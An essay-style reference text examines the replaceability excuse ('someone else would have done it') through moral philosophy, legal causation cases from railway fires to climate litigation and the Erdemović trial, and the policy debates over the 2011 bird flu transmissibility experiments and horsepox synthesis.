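Replaceability cases are nearly always cases of pre-emption, and often the replacement has not yet acted. When the French physicists published on neutrons in 1939, Columbia's papers were already with a journal, much as the poison was already in the man's stomach. The chemist's replacement, by contrast, is still waiting to hear about the job. Parfit's principle concerns acts that people have performed, and only the chemist has performed one. Putting both of them in the set means counting the replacement among those who did harm, for something he only would have done, which seems unfair to him.

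Petersson's *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* avoids the assumption that a set of acts itself does the harm. He argues that each act belongs to the set because of its causal connection to a particular harmful event, and that this connection may be what makes the act wrong, even if the act made no difference to the total harm. Applied to the laboratory, his account counts the chemist's work but not her replacement's willingness to do it.

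An act can cause something that would have happened without it. In his 1973 paper *Causation*, the American philosopher David Lewis suggested looking at the steps between the act and the outcome. Suppose the chemist makes a batch of nerve agent after the person who would have replaced her has taken another job. The deaths depend on that batch, and the batch depends on her, so she is a cause of the deaths, even though they would have happened if she had never been hired. The method has trouble when the backup cause is still operating at the last moment, as the poison is, and philosophers have proposed many repairs. Hardly anyone doubts that Y killed the man, however. Courts have to settle such cases with their own rules, which the next section covers.

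A consequentialist like Glover can accept these claims about causation and still ask why they matter. If the same people die either way, it may seem self-absorbed to care who made the batch that killed them.

### Blame when the outcome was fixed

The chemist might grant that she caused the harm but say that nobody should blame her for something she could not have prevented. An argument by the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt makes this excuse less convincing.

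Harry Frankfurt's 1969 paper *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* describes a case in which Black wants Jones to do a certain thing. Black would rather not interfere, but he is ready to force Jones if Jones seems about to choose otherwise. Jones makes the choice on his own, and Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done anything else, but he is as much to blame as if Black had not existed. Frankfurt argues that this is because Black's presence played no part in why Jones acted. He proposed that the lack of an alternative excuses people only when they acted solely because of it.

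By this standard, many scientists can't excuse themselves by saying that someone else would have done the work. At Los Alamos, Rotblat's colleagues mostly gave curiosity as their reason for staying, and they would presumably have been just as curious if nobody else could have done the work. Hinton offered the thought that someone else would have done it as a consolation, decades after he began. George has a better excuse, because he would take the job partly to keep a rival from getting it. But unlike Jones, he could refuse, even though the weapon would be made anyway.

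That difference led Peter van Inwagen, in *Ability and Responsibility* (1978), to a more moderate view. In his example, Gunnar shoots and kills Ridley, but something else would have killed Ridley if Gunnar had not. Van Inwagen distinguishes the particular event, Ridley's death by this bullet, from the general fact that Ridley is dead. Gunnar could have prevented the event but not the fact, so he is responsible only for the event. On this view, the chemist is responsible for her batch and for anyone it kills, but not for her country's having a nerve agent. This is about as much of an excuse as the replaceability argument could provide.

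In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that a person can be responsible for a harm that would have happened anyway. They ask whether the process that led to the harm would have had a different result if the person had acted differently, leaving out any backup that never started. Suppose a chemist makes a nerve agent that a replacement would otherwise have made. If we leave out the replacement, the agent would not exist had she not made it, so on their view she is responsible for its existence. Opponents can reply that leaving out the replacement assumes what she disputes, that the replacement doesn't affect her responsibility.

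### Complicity

Groups do most dangerous research, and some philosophers think the important question is whether a person took part. In *Complicity* (2000), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses the bombing of Dresden in February 1945, in which more than a thousand aircraft started fires that killed about 25,000 people. Nearly any airman could say that the city would have burned in the same way without him. Kutz rejects the principle that people are accountable only for the difference they make. He holds that people who intentionally take part in what a group does are accountable for it, however little their part changes the result. On this view, the chemist is accountable for her laboratory's project because she intends to do her share of it, even if someone else would have replaced her.

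This works well for employees, who knowingly join their laboratory's plan, but less well for a virologist when a stranger misuses her published method, because she and the stranger share no plan.

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. They consider how bad the main wrong is, how freely and knowingly someone contributed, how central the contribution was, and how far the contributor shared the wrongdoer's purpose. On their view, someone can be complicit even if their contribution turned out to be unnecessary, as long as it might have been necessary. So a replaceable chemist is complicit, but her contribution is less central than that of someone with a skill nobody else had.

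Lepora and Goodin also hold that being complicit can be right. One of their main cases is the aid agencies that ran camps for Rwandan refugees in Zaire after the genocide of 1994. Some of the killers controlled the camps and took some of the aid. Some agencies left, but on Lepora and Goodin's account, those that stayed could be complicit and still justified if they did enough good. Schindler's defence likewise rests on the lives he saved, and the fact that another manager would have run the factory adds little to it.

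### Helping without making a difference

Since about 2010, much of the argument has moved to everyday cases such as driving, flying and buying meat, where one person's choice seems to change nothing. Philosophers call this the inefficacy problem. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan argues that such a choice has a small chance of changing a great deal, and that this chance is enough to count against it.

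To apply this to the chemist, suppose the weapon would kill 10,000 people and four others could make it, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of refusing. If she refuses, the chance that nobody makes it is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 per cent, so her refusal saves 81 lives on average. With ten others, it saves 0.06. The calculation therefore gives a strong reason to refuse when there are few possible replacements and almost none when there are many. Mark Budolfson made a related objection to Kagan in 2019, arguing that supply chains have so much slack that the average effect of one purchase can be far smaller than its share of the total. A laboratory with a long waiting list has similar slack, because it can replace a researcher who refuses.

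Julia Nefsky tried to explain the reason to refuse without relying on a small chance of making a difference. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), she argues that an act can help to bring about a result even if the result doesn't depend on that act. The result must still be in doubt, and it must depend partly on whether enough people act that way. A chemist who refuses while the laboratory is struggling to recruit helps to prevent the weapon, even if the laboratory later finds someone else. If a hundred people are certain to take the job, her refusal can't help, and she needs some other reason to refuse.

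Mattias Gunnemyr and Caroline Touborg go further in *Reasons for Action* (2023). They hold that people have reason to care how secure an outcome is, or roughly how much would have to be different for it not to happen. If five chemists are willing to make a weapon, all five would have to change their minds to prevent it, but if one refuses, only four would. Her refusal makes the weapon's existence a little less secure, which on this view gives her a reason to refuse even when the other four are sure to go ahead. How strong that reason is remains unclear. If the weapon will exist anyway, it is fair to ask why it should matter that it came slightly closer to not existing.

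### What each view allows

These views can be compared on a single case in which an equally capable replacement is certain to start immediately and refusing has no side effects.

| View | What the replaceability argument does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each act judged by its own results (Glover) | Justifies | The world is no worse for her accepting |
| Helping (Nefsky) | Removes one reason to refuse | The outcome is no longer in doubt |
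| Particular events (van Inwagen) | Excuses in part | She answers for her batch, but not for the weapon's existence |
| Degrees of complicity (Lepora and Goodin) | Excuses in part | Her contribution is less central |
| Security of outcomes (Gunnemyr and Touborg) | Fails to remove the reason to refuse | The weapon is more secure if she accepts |
| Integrity (Williams) | Fails for George | He would have to abandon a deep commitment |
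| Causal connection (Petersson) | Fails, if that connection makes an act wrong | Her work led to the harm |
| Participation (Kutz) | Fails | She intentionally took part |

Parfit's own principle is missing because it is unclear whether a replacement who never acted can belong to a set of acts.

Only the first view makes the argument a full justification, and it would also justify a hired killer if an equally capable rival would otherwise do the job. Many people take that as proof that the view is false. Its defenders can reply that real killers' choices nearly always have side effects, and that people's reactions to an imaginary case without any are a poor guide. This disagreement is hard to resolve. But even if the consequentialists are right, the argument justifies the research only when a replacement is close to certain, and a chemist who has to guess still needs Kagan's calculation.

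### Scientists in particular

Scientists have often used another defence, that thinking about consequences is not their job. Koepsell (2009), in *On Genies and Bottles*, describes it as an age-old maxim that the blame belongs to the technologists and politicians who use the science. He thinks scientists should reconsider this now that some research, such as work on smallpox, could threaten whole species.

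Douglas (2003) argues in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* that the defence fails. Everyone has a general duty not to create unreasonable risks, whether knowingly (recklessness) or by failing to notice them (negligence). A role can sometimes relieve people of general duties. A defence lawyer, for example, need not report a client's past crimes, but only because the legal system gives other people the job of uncovering them. Science has no such arrangement. Setting one up would require overseers with the power to intervene at every stage of a project, and scientists would lose the freedom they were trying to protect.

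She does not discuss replaceability, and her definition of recklessness leaves open whether it matters. Her example of carelessness is a person who sets fire to a dry field to clear it and lets the fire spread. Suppose a neighbour was about to burn the same field just as carelessly. The person's fire then created an unreasonable risk compared with no fire, but no added risk compared with the neighbour's fire. Most people would blame the person who lit the fire, which suggests that they compare it with no fire. They may do so partly because a court or an insurer could never be sure what the neighbour would have done.

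Douglas's account of how scientists work does count against step 3. Many of the choices that matter for safety are made in the details of the methods and the handling of data, and may not appear in the published report. Before the first atomic test, Hans Bethe investigated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and found that it could not. Douglas asks who except the scientists on the project could have thought of the danger and ruled it out. A scientist who claims that a replacement would have done the same work is therefore claiming that the replacement would have made the same dozens of small decisions, which outsiders never see.

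*The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (2014) argues that a researcher whose findings others might misuse bears a burden of deliberation. She can meet it by working out the likely uses and deciding whether to go on, or by changing the situation so that the problem goes away, for instance by finding a new way to prevent misuse. Many scientists have denied that they have any such burden. A chemist who finds out who else could do the work, how soon and how well partly meets this burden, but one who only assumes that somebody could does not meet it at all.

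## How courts treat harm that would have happened anyway

Courts usually decide whether an act caused a harm by asking whether the harm would have happened without it, which is called the but-for test. In a civil case, the person suing must show that the defendant's wrongful conduct was more likely than not necessary for the injury (Robertson 2009). A driver who runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's leg caused the injury because the cyclist would not have been hurt if the driver had stopped.

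The but-for test goes wrong when harm is overdetermined, as it was for Parfit's two gunmen. Suppose two campers who have never met each leave a fire burning. The fires join and destroy a farmhouse, which either fire alone would have destroyed at the same hour. Each camper can truthfully say, "The house would have burned without my fire," so under the test neither caused the loss, although the house burned only because of what they did.

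### The merged fires

American courts faced this problem in cases about fires started by sparks from steam locomotives. In *Cook v. Minneapolis, St. P. & S. S. M. Ry. Co.* (1898), a fire that a railway had carelessly started met another fire, of unknown origin, near the plaintiffs' property. Either fire alone would have destroyed the property at the same time, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that the railway was not liable.

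Minnesota's highest court refused to follow that ruling. Jacob Anderson said that a locomotive had set fire to a bog near his land in August 1918, and that the fire smouldered until 12 October, then flared up and burned his property. One of the fires that swept north-eastern Minnesota that day reached the property shortly afterwards. The trial judge told the jury to hold the railway liable if the bog fire was a "material or substantial factor" in the damage, and the jury awarded Anderson $2,162.83. Lees (1920), in *Anderson v. Minneapolis, S.P. & S.S.M.R. Co*, upheld the verdict. He wrote that if fires from two railways had joined, both companies would have been liable, even if either fire would have been enough to cause the damage. Under the Wisconsin rule, a railway would escape liability merely because the other fire's origin was unknown. A Minnesota statute already made railways pay for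 fires their engines set, even if they had not been careless, but Lees thought the result would be the same without it.

Wisconsin's court returned to the question in *Kingston v. Chicago and North Western Railway*. A locomotive started a fire that joined another of unknown origin 940 feet from Kingston's property, and the combined fire destroyed the property. Owen (1927), writing for the court, held the railway liable for the whole loss. He reasoned that if each wrongdoer could use the other's wrong as a defence, both would escape liability and the innocent victim would bear the loss. He was willing to excuse a railway whose fire had joined one started by lightning, or one so much larger that it absorbed the railway's fire, but the railway would have to prove this.

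Owen considered another human wrongdoer a worse excuse than lightning. People who say that someone else would have done it are making the kind of excuse he rejected, because they are pointing to another person. The comparison is imperfect because both fires in his case were already burning, whereas the nerve-agent chemist's replacement hasn't made anything yet.

### A necessary part of a sufficient set

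The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises American case law in volumes called Restatements, which courts often follow but need not. The third Restatement of Torts (the law of civil wrongs) keeps the but-for test as its general rule. Section 27, which Open Casebook reprints, adds that if several acts occur and each would have caused the harm at the same time without the others, each counts as a cause.

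Sebok (2024) reads section 27 as firmly following *Anderson*. Section 27 applies even when one of the causes is innocent, so a lightning fire would not stop the railway's fire from being a cause. Sebok points out in *Damages* that section 27 leaves the division of liability, and so whether the railway must pay for everything, to a later volume on remedies.

Earlier Restatements made "substantial factor" an alternative to the but-for test, but the third dropped it. Garmisa (2021) reports that the highest court in Massachusetts found the reasons for the change persuasive and decided to use the but-for test in most cases, even those with several alleged causes. One reason, according to the law firm Morrison Mahoney, is that something either is a cause or isn't, and asking whether it was "substantial" invites the jury to make a value judgment.

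The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a more general test in 1985, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under his NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test, something is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that actually existed and were together enough to produce the result.

1. List what was present: the first camper's fire, the second camper's fire, dry grass leading to the house, and the wind.
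2. Pick a set that was enough to burn the house, such as the first camper's fire, the grass and the wind.
3. Remove the first camper's fire from that set. Grass and wind don't burn a house by themselves, so her fire was necessary to the set and is a cause.
4. Repeat with the second camper's fire in place of hers. His fire is a cause too.

When there is only one fire, this gives the same answer as the but-for test. It also covers cases in which no single act is enough. Suppose three small fires join, and any two of them would have burned the house. No single fire was necessary or sufficient. But the first and second together were enough, and neither was enough alone, so each is a cause. The third is a cause for the same reason. In a 2021 insurance case, the UK Supreme Court used a similar example, in which 20 people push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. The judges thought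 it natural to call each person's push a cause.

The chemist is also a cause under the NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test. Her work, her equipment and the order to use the weapon were together enough to cause the deaths, and the equipment and the order would not have been enough without her work. As in Petersson's account, her potential replacement's willingness to do the work doesn't count, because he never made a weapon.

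The test's weakness is that it counts too many things as causes. Suppose a house burns once 100 units of heat reach it, and a forest fire is about to deliver 1,000 when somebody adds a match worth one. The match counts as a cause because it and 99 of the forest fire's units are together just enough to burn the house. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, treats causation and liability as separate questions, so a court can call the match a cause without holding the person who added it liable. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, reported that most scholars thought Wright had improved on Hart and Honoré. Wright says that courts increasingly accept the test once they learn of it.

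### What the defendant owes

After finding a defendant responsible, a court must still value what the victim lost, and that value can depend heavily on what would have happened anyway. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas* (1932), a New Hampshire boy lost his balance on a bridge and grabbed an electric company's wire, which killed him. The court let the claim go to a jury but said the award should depend on what the fall would have done to him. If it would have killed him, the company had taken only moments of life and would owe little or nothing for his death. If it would have crippled him, the company would owe what he could have earned with that injury.

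Two English cases show that it matters what the other cause was. In *Baker v Willoughby* (1969), a careless driver injured a man's leg. Before the trial, a robber shot the man in the same leg, which had to be amputated. The driver argued that he owed nothing for the period after the shooting because the injured leg no longer existed. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that he still owed damages for that period. The robber, if caught, would have owed only for the loss of an already damaged leg, so accepting the driver's argument would have left the victim without full compensation.

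In *Jobling v Associated Dairies* (1981), a shop manager slipped at work through his employer's fault and lost half his earning capacity. Three years later, before the trial, doctors found that he had an unrelated spinal disease that left him unable to work at all. The House of Lords held that the employer was not liable for earnings lost after that, since the disease would have stopped him working anyway. The judges criticised the reasoning in *Baker* but did not overrule it, and some thought it might still apply in cases with two wrongdoers.

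The legal scholar Sandy Steel summarized the English rule in an email exchange, *Blaming the Scots for the common law's factual causation follies* (2011). With some exceptions, claimants have to prove that the breach of duty made them worse off or, if the loss would have happened anyway, that it would have happened through another wrong. A defendant can therefore owe less if the claimant would have suffered the loss lawfully, but not if someone else would have wrongfully caused it. That distinction may help scientists, because most dangerous research is legal, and a court might treat a lawful replacement more like the disease in *Jobling* than the robber in *Baker*.

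### Killing someone who would have died

Criminal law is stricter about death, because everyone dies eventually and every killing only brings a death forward. In *R v Dyson* (1908), a father had beaten a child who also had meningitis. The English appeal court said it would be no defence that the disease would soon have killed the child, if the beating had made death come sooner. It quashed the conviction, but only because the trial judge had let the jury rely on injuries inflicted too long before the death. At the 1957 trial of John Bodkin Adams, a doctor acquitted of murdering a patient, the judge told the jury that cutting a life short by weeks or months was murder as much as cutting it short by years. Shortening a life even slightly is therefore enough for guilt, though the amount of time lost may affect the sentence.

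The but-for test still applies, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Burrage v. United States* (2014) shows. Joshua Banka died after a binge on several drugs, including heroin he had bought from Marcus Burrage. Federal law set a minimum sentence of 20 years for the sale if death "results from" use of the drug. Neither of the two medical experts could say that Banka would have lived without the heroin, though one testified that his death would have been much less likely. The justices unanimously reversed Burrage's conviction for a sale resulting in death, because "results from" ordinarily means that the death would not have happened otherwise. He remained guilty of selling heroin.

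The Court gave the example of a baseball team that wins 1–0 after a home run by its first batter. That win resulted from the home run, but nobody would say the same if the team had won 5–2. The Court also described two attackers who inflict fatal wounds at the same moment, one with a knife and the other with a gun, and noted that courts generally hold the stabber guilty of homicide. But it did not decide whether to apply that rule to drug deaths, since no expert had said that the heroin alone would have killed Banka.

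Banka could presumably have bought heroin from another dealer. That would not have helped Burrage, because under the statute the question is whether the death resulted from using the drug he sold. The comparison is with what would have happened that night if Banka had taken no heroin from Burrage. It leaves out heroin he might have bought from another dealer, because none was in his body.

### Dražen Erdemović

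In July 1995, after the fall of Srebrenica in Bosnia, a firing squad at a farm near Pilica shot about 1,200 Muslim men and boys. Dražen Erdemović, a Croat serving in the Bosnian Serb army, killed about 70 of them. He said he had refused at first and that his superiors had told him he could join the victims. He confessed and pleaded guilty at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which sentenced him to ten years. On appeal, the judges had to decide whether the threat to his life (duress) could acquit him if the victims would have died whatever he did. They decided by three votes to two that it could not, according to the ICTY's press release on the ruling, *Erdemovic case* (1997).

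Antonio Cassese, one of the two dissenters, thought duress could be a defence to killing innocent people. *Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cassese* (Cassese, 1997) lists four conditions for duress. The accused must face an immediate threat to life or limb and have no other adequate way to avoid it, the crime must not be out of proportion to the threat, and the accused must not have voluntarily put himself in that position. Killing an innocent person to save oneself normally fails the test of proportion. But if other soldiers would certainly or very probably kill the victims anyway, Cassese argued, refusing adds one death and saves nobody. He imagined a van driver who unknowingly brings prisoners to an execution. The killers then order him to shoot one of the prisoners or die.

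Ninian Stephen, the other dissenter, argued in his 1997 ICTY opinion that the old English rule against killing under duress came from cases where the choice was between one life and another. He wrote that English judges had never had to consider a choice between losing one life and losing both. He also considered the evidence that others would have done the killing if Erdemović had refused. By Erdemović's account, some of his squad refused an order later that day to kill another 500 people in a hall, and other soldiers killed everyone in it. Scientists who make the replaceability argument usually have much weaker evidence.

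Gabrielle Kirk McDonald and Lal Chand Vohrah, in the majority, did not dispute that the victims would have died anyway. In their joint opinion for the ICTY (1997), they refused to weigh lives against each other because the law of war must make it plain to soldiers that they may not kill innocent people. They also found the proposed exception arbitrary, since it would acquit a man whose victims were doomed but convict a father who shot someone to save his child. They preferred to reduce the sentence, to nothing if necessary. Cassese replied that a conviction still implies that the accused should have acted differently. Erdemović pleaded guilty again, this time to a war crime, and in 1998 a new panel sentenced him to five years.

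All five judges were considering a man who said he had been threatened with death. For Cassese, the fact that others would have killed the victims anyway satisfied only the proportionality condition, and the other three still had to be met. He would also have denied the defence to anyone who had knowingly joined a unit set up to commit such crimes. A chemist who applies for a job at a weapons laboratory has not been threatened and has chosen to be there, so even the dissent gives her very little support.

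The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, considered the same massacres in 2007, when Bosnia sued Serbia. It found that Serbia had broken its duty to try to prevent genocide. Proving that its efforts would have failed would not have excused Serbia, partly because the combined efforts of several states might have succeeded. But the court awarded no money for that failure, because Bosnia had not shown that action by Serbia would have averted the genocide.

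### "Others will supply it" in climate cases

Lawsuits over fossil fuels come closest to the replaceability argument, because the company or government often replies that others will supply the same coal or oil. Stopping one mine would do nothing for the climate if rivals replaced every tonne, but markets usually replace only part of the lost supply.

Courts in Queensland, Australia, accepted the claim in a case about the Alpha coal mine. The Land Court found that demand determined how much coal power stations burned, so they would buy it elsewhere if the mine did not open. In 2016 the state's Court of Appeal held that the Land Court was entitled to make this finding. In 2022, after hearing new evidence on the coal market, the Land Court was not persuaded that Waratah Coal's proposed mine would make no difference.

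In *WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management* (2017), a US federal appeals court rejected the assumption that coal from elsewhere would fully replace any coal the bureau didn't lease. The bureau had relied on this assumption when it leased coal in Wyoming's Powder River Basin. The court found no support for it in the bureau's record and thought it contradicted basic economics, since some buyers would switch to other fuels if such a large supply disappeared.

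*Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* (2019) concerned a proposed coking-coal mine near a small town in New South Wales. The company argued that steelmakers would otherwise get their coal from other mines, perhaps with higher emissions. Judge Brian Preston found that it had not proved this. He added that an unacceptable impact doesn't become acceptable because a hypothetical mine might have the same one. That reasoning would count against the company's argument even if its evidence were better. He also refused the mine because of its effects on the landscape and the community.

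Dutch courts disagreed about Shell's argument that competitors would take its place if it cut back. In 2021 the Hague District Court ordered the company to cut its net emissions by 45 per cent from 2019 levels by 2030, including those from the fuel its customers burn. The court doubted that competitors would replace Shell completely, and said that other companies had a responsibility to cut emissions too.

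In November 2024 the Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order. It agreed that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions, but found no scientific consensus on the percentage by which a single company must cut them. It also accepted a narrow form of the replacement claim. Shell resells much fuel that other companies produce, so it could obey the order by giving up some of that trade. Another dealer would then sell the same fuel to the same customers, and emissions would not fall. This argument depends on Shell's role as a reseller, and it doesn't apply in the same way to leaving oil in the ground. The court said that opening new oil and gas fields might conflict with Shell's duty. Milieudefensie, the environmental group that had sued, took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court in 2025.

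In *Finch* (2024), the UK Supreme Court dealt with an earlier stage, the assessment that a council must make before it permits a project. Surrey's council had approved oil wells without counting the emissions from burning the oil. The court held, by three votes to two, that the council should have counted them, because everyone agreed that any oil produced would certainly be burned. It did not have to decide whether other oil would have been burned instead if the wells had not gone ahead. Three months later, the High Court applied the ruling to a planned coal mine at Whitehaven. It quashed the permission and found that the government had made a legal error in accepting that the mine would cause no net increase in emissions.

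Governments similarly argue that their country's share of emissions is too small to matter and that others will go on emitting. In *Urgenda* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court rejected this argument and upheld an order to cut national emissions by at least 25 per cent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. It reasoned that every country could otherwise avoid doing its part by pointing to the rest, and that no reduction is negligible because the world can emit only so much more carbon. The evidence showed that each tonne adds to warming, so each country's emissions do a small amount of additional harm, as each of Glover's bandits does. The judges therefore did not need to find anyone responsible for harm that would have happened anyway. The European Court of Human Rights ruled similarly against Switzerland in 2024. It did not require proof that government action would have prevented the harm, only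 that reasonable measures could have had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm.

In a non-binding advisory opinion of July 2025, the ICJ said that any state may break international law by failing to protect the climate from emissions, including by producing, licensing or subsidising fossil fuels. It also said that an injured state may hold one emitter responsible without suing them all, and that science can determine each state's contribution. For compensation, however, the court required a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the wrongful act and the damage. If judges apply this test as they did to Serbia, a state whose oil others would have replaced could breach its duty but owe no compensation for a particular flood.

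## Bird flu and horsepox research

In 2011, two groups altered a bird flu virus so that it spread between mammals. Their defenders said that other laboratories could do the work anyway, and that the virus might evolve the same ability by itself. Weapons chemists can't make the second argument. It is weaker than it sounds, because a natural virus wouldn't take the place of a laboratory one, and the world could have both. It sounds strong because evolution, unlike a scientist, can't decide against producing the virus.

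### The bird flu experiments

H5N1 is a strain of influenza that mainly infects birds. By the end of 2011, it had killed about 60 per cent of the several hundred people with confirmed infections, nearly all of whom had caught it from birds. Virologists disagreed about whether it could ever spread through the air between people, as seasonal flu does. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tried to answer that question, both with funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Each produced a virus that passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

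The American government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent panel, whether the journals should publish the papers. Its members deliberated for five and a half weeks, exchanging hundreds of emails and holding more than 24 hours of conference calls, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. On 21 November 2011 they advised the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the work. The board had never before advised a journal to withhold anything.

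In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days. The pause lasted a year. As with the 1974 pause in recombinant DNA work, the scientists best placed to break the agreement had signed it. The agreement covered new experiments, so it did not settle what to do with the two papers.

At the end of March the board reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further changes. The majority explained in the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) that the revised papers did not seem to give anyone the means to do harm in the near term, that the data might help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation on flu. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would directly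 help someone who wanted to misuse it. They also doubted that health officials could use the data soon, since flu monitoring systems could not spot a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

The majority didn't argue that somebody else would have published the work. They said they would have had to reconsider if the papers had shown how to make a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, complained that the government had arranged the meeting to produce the result it got.

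The US health secretary accepted the board's advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government had made him apply for an export licence.

### Would nature have done it?

Kawaoka argued in *Nature* in January 2012 that bird flu viruses already in circulation were a threat, and that it would be irresponsible not to study how they might come to spread between people. This is a good reason to study them if the research helps people prepare. But the argument rests on those benefits, so it would be just as strong if no other laboratory could do the work.

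One difficulty with this as a replaceability argument is that it shows only that nature could produce such a virus, not that it would. The dissenters pointed out that viruses in the wild may not follow the path they took in the laboratory. In the twelve years after the papers appeared, H5N1 spread around the world in birds, reached American dairy cattle and infected dozens of farm workers, yet by the end of 2024 health agencies had reported no sustained spread from person to person. That may still happen, but anyone who said in 2012 that it was about to happen was wrong.

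The other difficulty is that the risks add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bird flu pandemic has a 1 per cent chance each year of starting naturally and a 0.1 per cent chance of starting through a laboratory accident. The total risk is about 1.1 per cent. Doing the research doesn't in itself reduce the natural risk, so the natural risk doesn't justify the added one. The research lowers the total only if its findings cut the natural risk by more than a tenth.

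Critics therefore tried to estimate the accident risk. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), by Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani, cites a rate of about two staff infections per 1,000 laboratory-years in American laboratories at the relevant safety level. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have an almost 20 per cent chance of infecting at least one worker. If one such infection in ten led to widespread transmission, the programme would have about a 2 per cent chance of starting a pandemic.

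Fouchier replied that the general record did not apply to his laboratory, which had stricter precautions than most. He calculated that an escape leading to spread among people would happen less than once in 33 billion years. His critics thought no estimate that allowed for human error could be that low. Fouchier's estimate also covered only one careful laboratory, while Lipsitch and Galvani's covered the whole field. If other laboratories would repeat the work, as Fouchier's defenders said, the risk from the whole field is the one that matters.

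### Would another laboratory have done it?

There was evidence that other laboratories would have done similar bird flu experiments. The NSABB noted that Fouchier's and Kawaoka's groups had both used well-known techniques, and that these and other laboratories would probably consider more experiments of the same type. In May 2013 a group in Harbin, led by Chen Hualan, reported bird flu viruses that spread between guinea pigs. If that result was a fair substitute, the work would have been delayed by about a year without Fouchier and Kawaoka.

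The NIH had funded both of the original groups, Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Each scientist could argue that the other would have done the work anyway, but the NIH could have stopped both by refusing their grants. An argument that may excuse a scientist can therefore fail to excuse whoever funds the whole field.

Supporters of full publication also said that redaction would fail. Fouchier had already described his work at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and reviewers and colleagues had seen the manuscripts. The government also had no lawful and workable way to give the redacted details only to people who needed them. All the board's members, including the dissenters, agreed that the government urgently needed one. In 1940 Gregory Breit had set up such a system for fission papers within weeks, but he was dealing with a small group of physicists who mostly feared the same enemy. Flu laboratories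 in Indonesia, Egypt and China had less reason to trust an American committee to decide what they could read.

Withholding dangerous information can be useful even if it leaks, because leaks may reach colleagues long before they reach anyone dangerous. In 2013, researchers in California who believed they had found a new type of botulinum toxin, which existing antitoxins might not stop, kept its genetic sequence out of public databases. The delay did little harm, and by the time the sequence was released, tests had shown that an existing antitoxin worked.

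More fundamentally, the defence conflicted with the researchers' claim that the experiments had taught the world something important. The NSABB agreed with that claim, writing that until then it had been uncertain whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. But if virologists were uncertain, so was anyone who wanted a weapon, and the experiments removed the uncertainty for both. If everybody already knew that it was possible, there was less reason to take the risk of proving it.

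### The funding pause

The voluntary pause ended in January 2013, but the argument about accidents continued. In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories had several safety failures. One laboratory exposed dozens of staff to anthrax, another sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in an NIH storeroom. That October the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza or the coronaviruses SARS and MERS more dangerous in mammals.

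The pause lasted until December 2017, when the government replaced it with case-by-case review. *Science* reported in 2019 that reviewers had cleared both Fouchier's and Kawaoka's groups to resume. Fouchier worked in the Netherlands, so the American pause had also affected one of the foreign scientists most likely to do the work if American labs did not.

### Horsepox

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially keep the virus. Horsepox is a related virus that is not known to cause serious disease in people and may no longer exist in the wild. In 2016 the virologist David Evans, of the University of Alberta in Canada, told a World Health Organization (WHO) committee that his team had built horsepox from synthetic DNA. Tonix, an American drug company, had paid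 for the work because it hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. An article in *Science* made the work widely known in July 2017, and *PLOS ONE* published the paper in January 2018.

Critics worried that the same approach might be used to recreate smallpox. Evans answered that the risk had always been there. Scientists had built the much smaller polio virus from scratch in 2002, and in 2015 a group advising the WHO had concluded that recreating smallpox was technically possible. Evans thought that governments needed to accept this and plan for it. In *PLoS Pathogens* (2018), he and his colleague Ryan Noyce argued that attempts to stop technological advances had always failed, and that it made more sense to regulate the products. The cases that Grace and Maas collected count against the claim that such attempts had always failed.

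Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity scholar at George Mason University, concluded in *mSphere* in 2018 that the scientific case for a horsepox vaccine was weak and the business case weaker. Governments already had smallpox vaccines, including a safer modern one, and there were few other customers. He also thought the horsepox paper made it easier to recreate smallpox by showing that the method worked on a close relative. If Koblentz is right, it is hard to see who else would have done the work, since another team would have had to spend money on it for the same doubtful reason.

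Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, didn't think scientists should take on serious new risks to prove that a danger is real. On this view, it would have been enough to agree that the synthesis was feasible, and governments could have acted on the 2015 advice without waiting for a demonstration.

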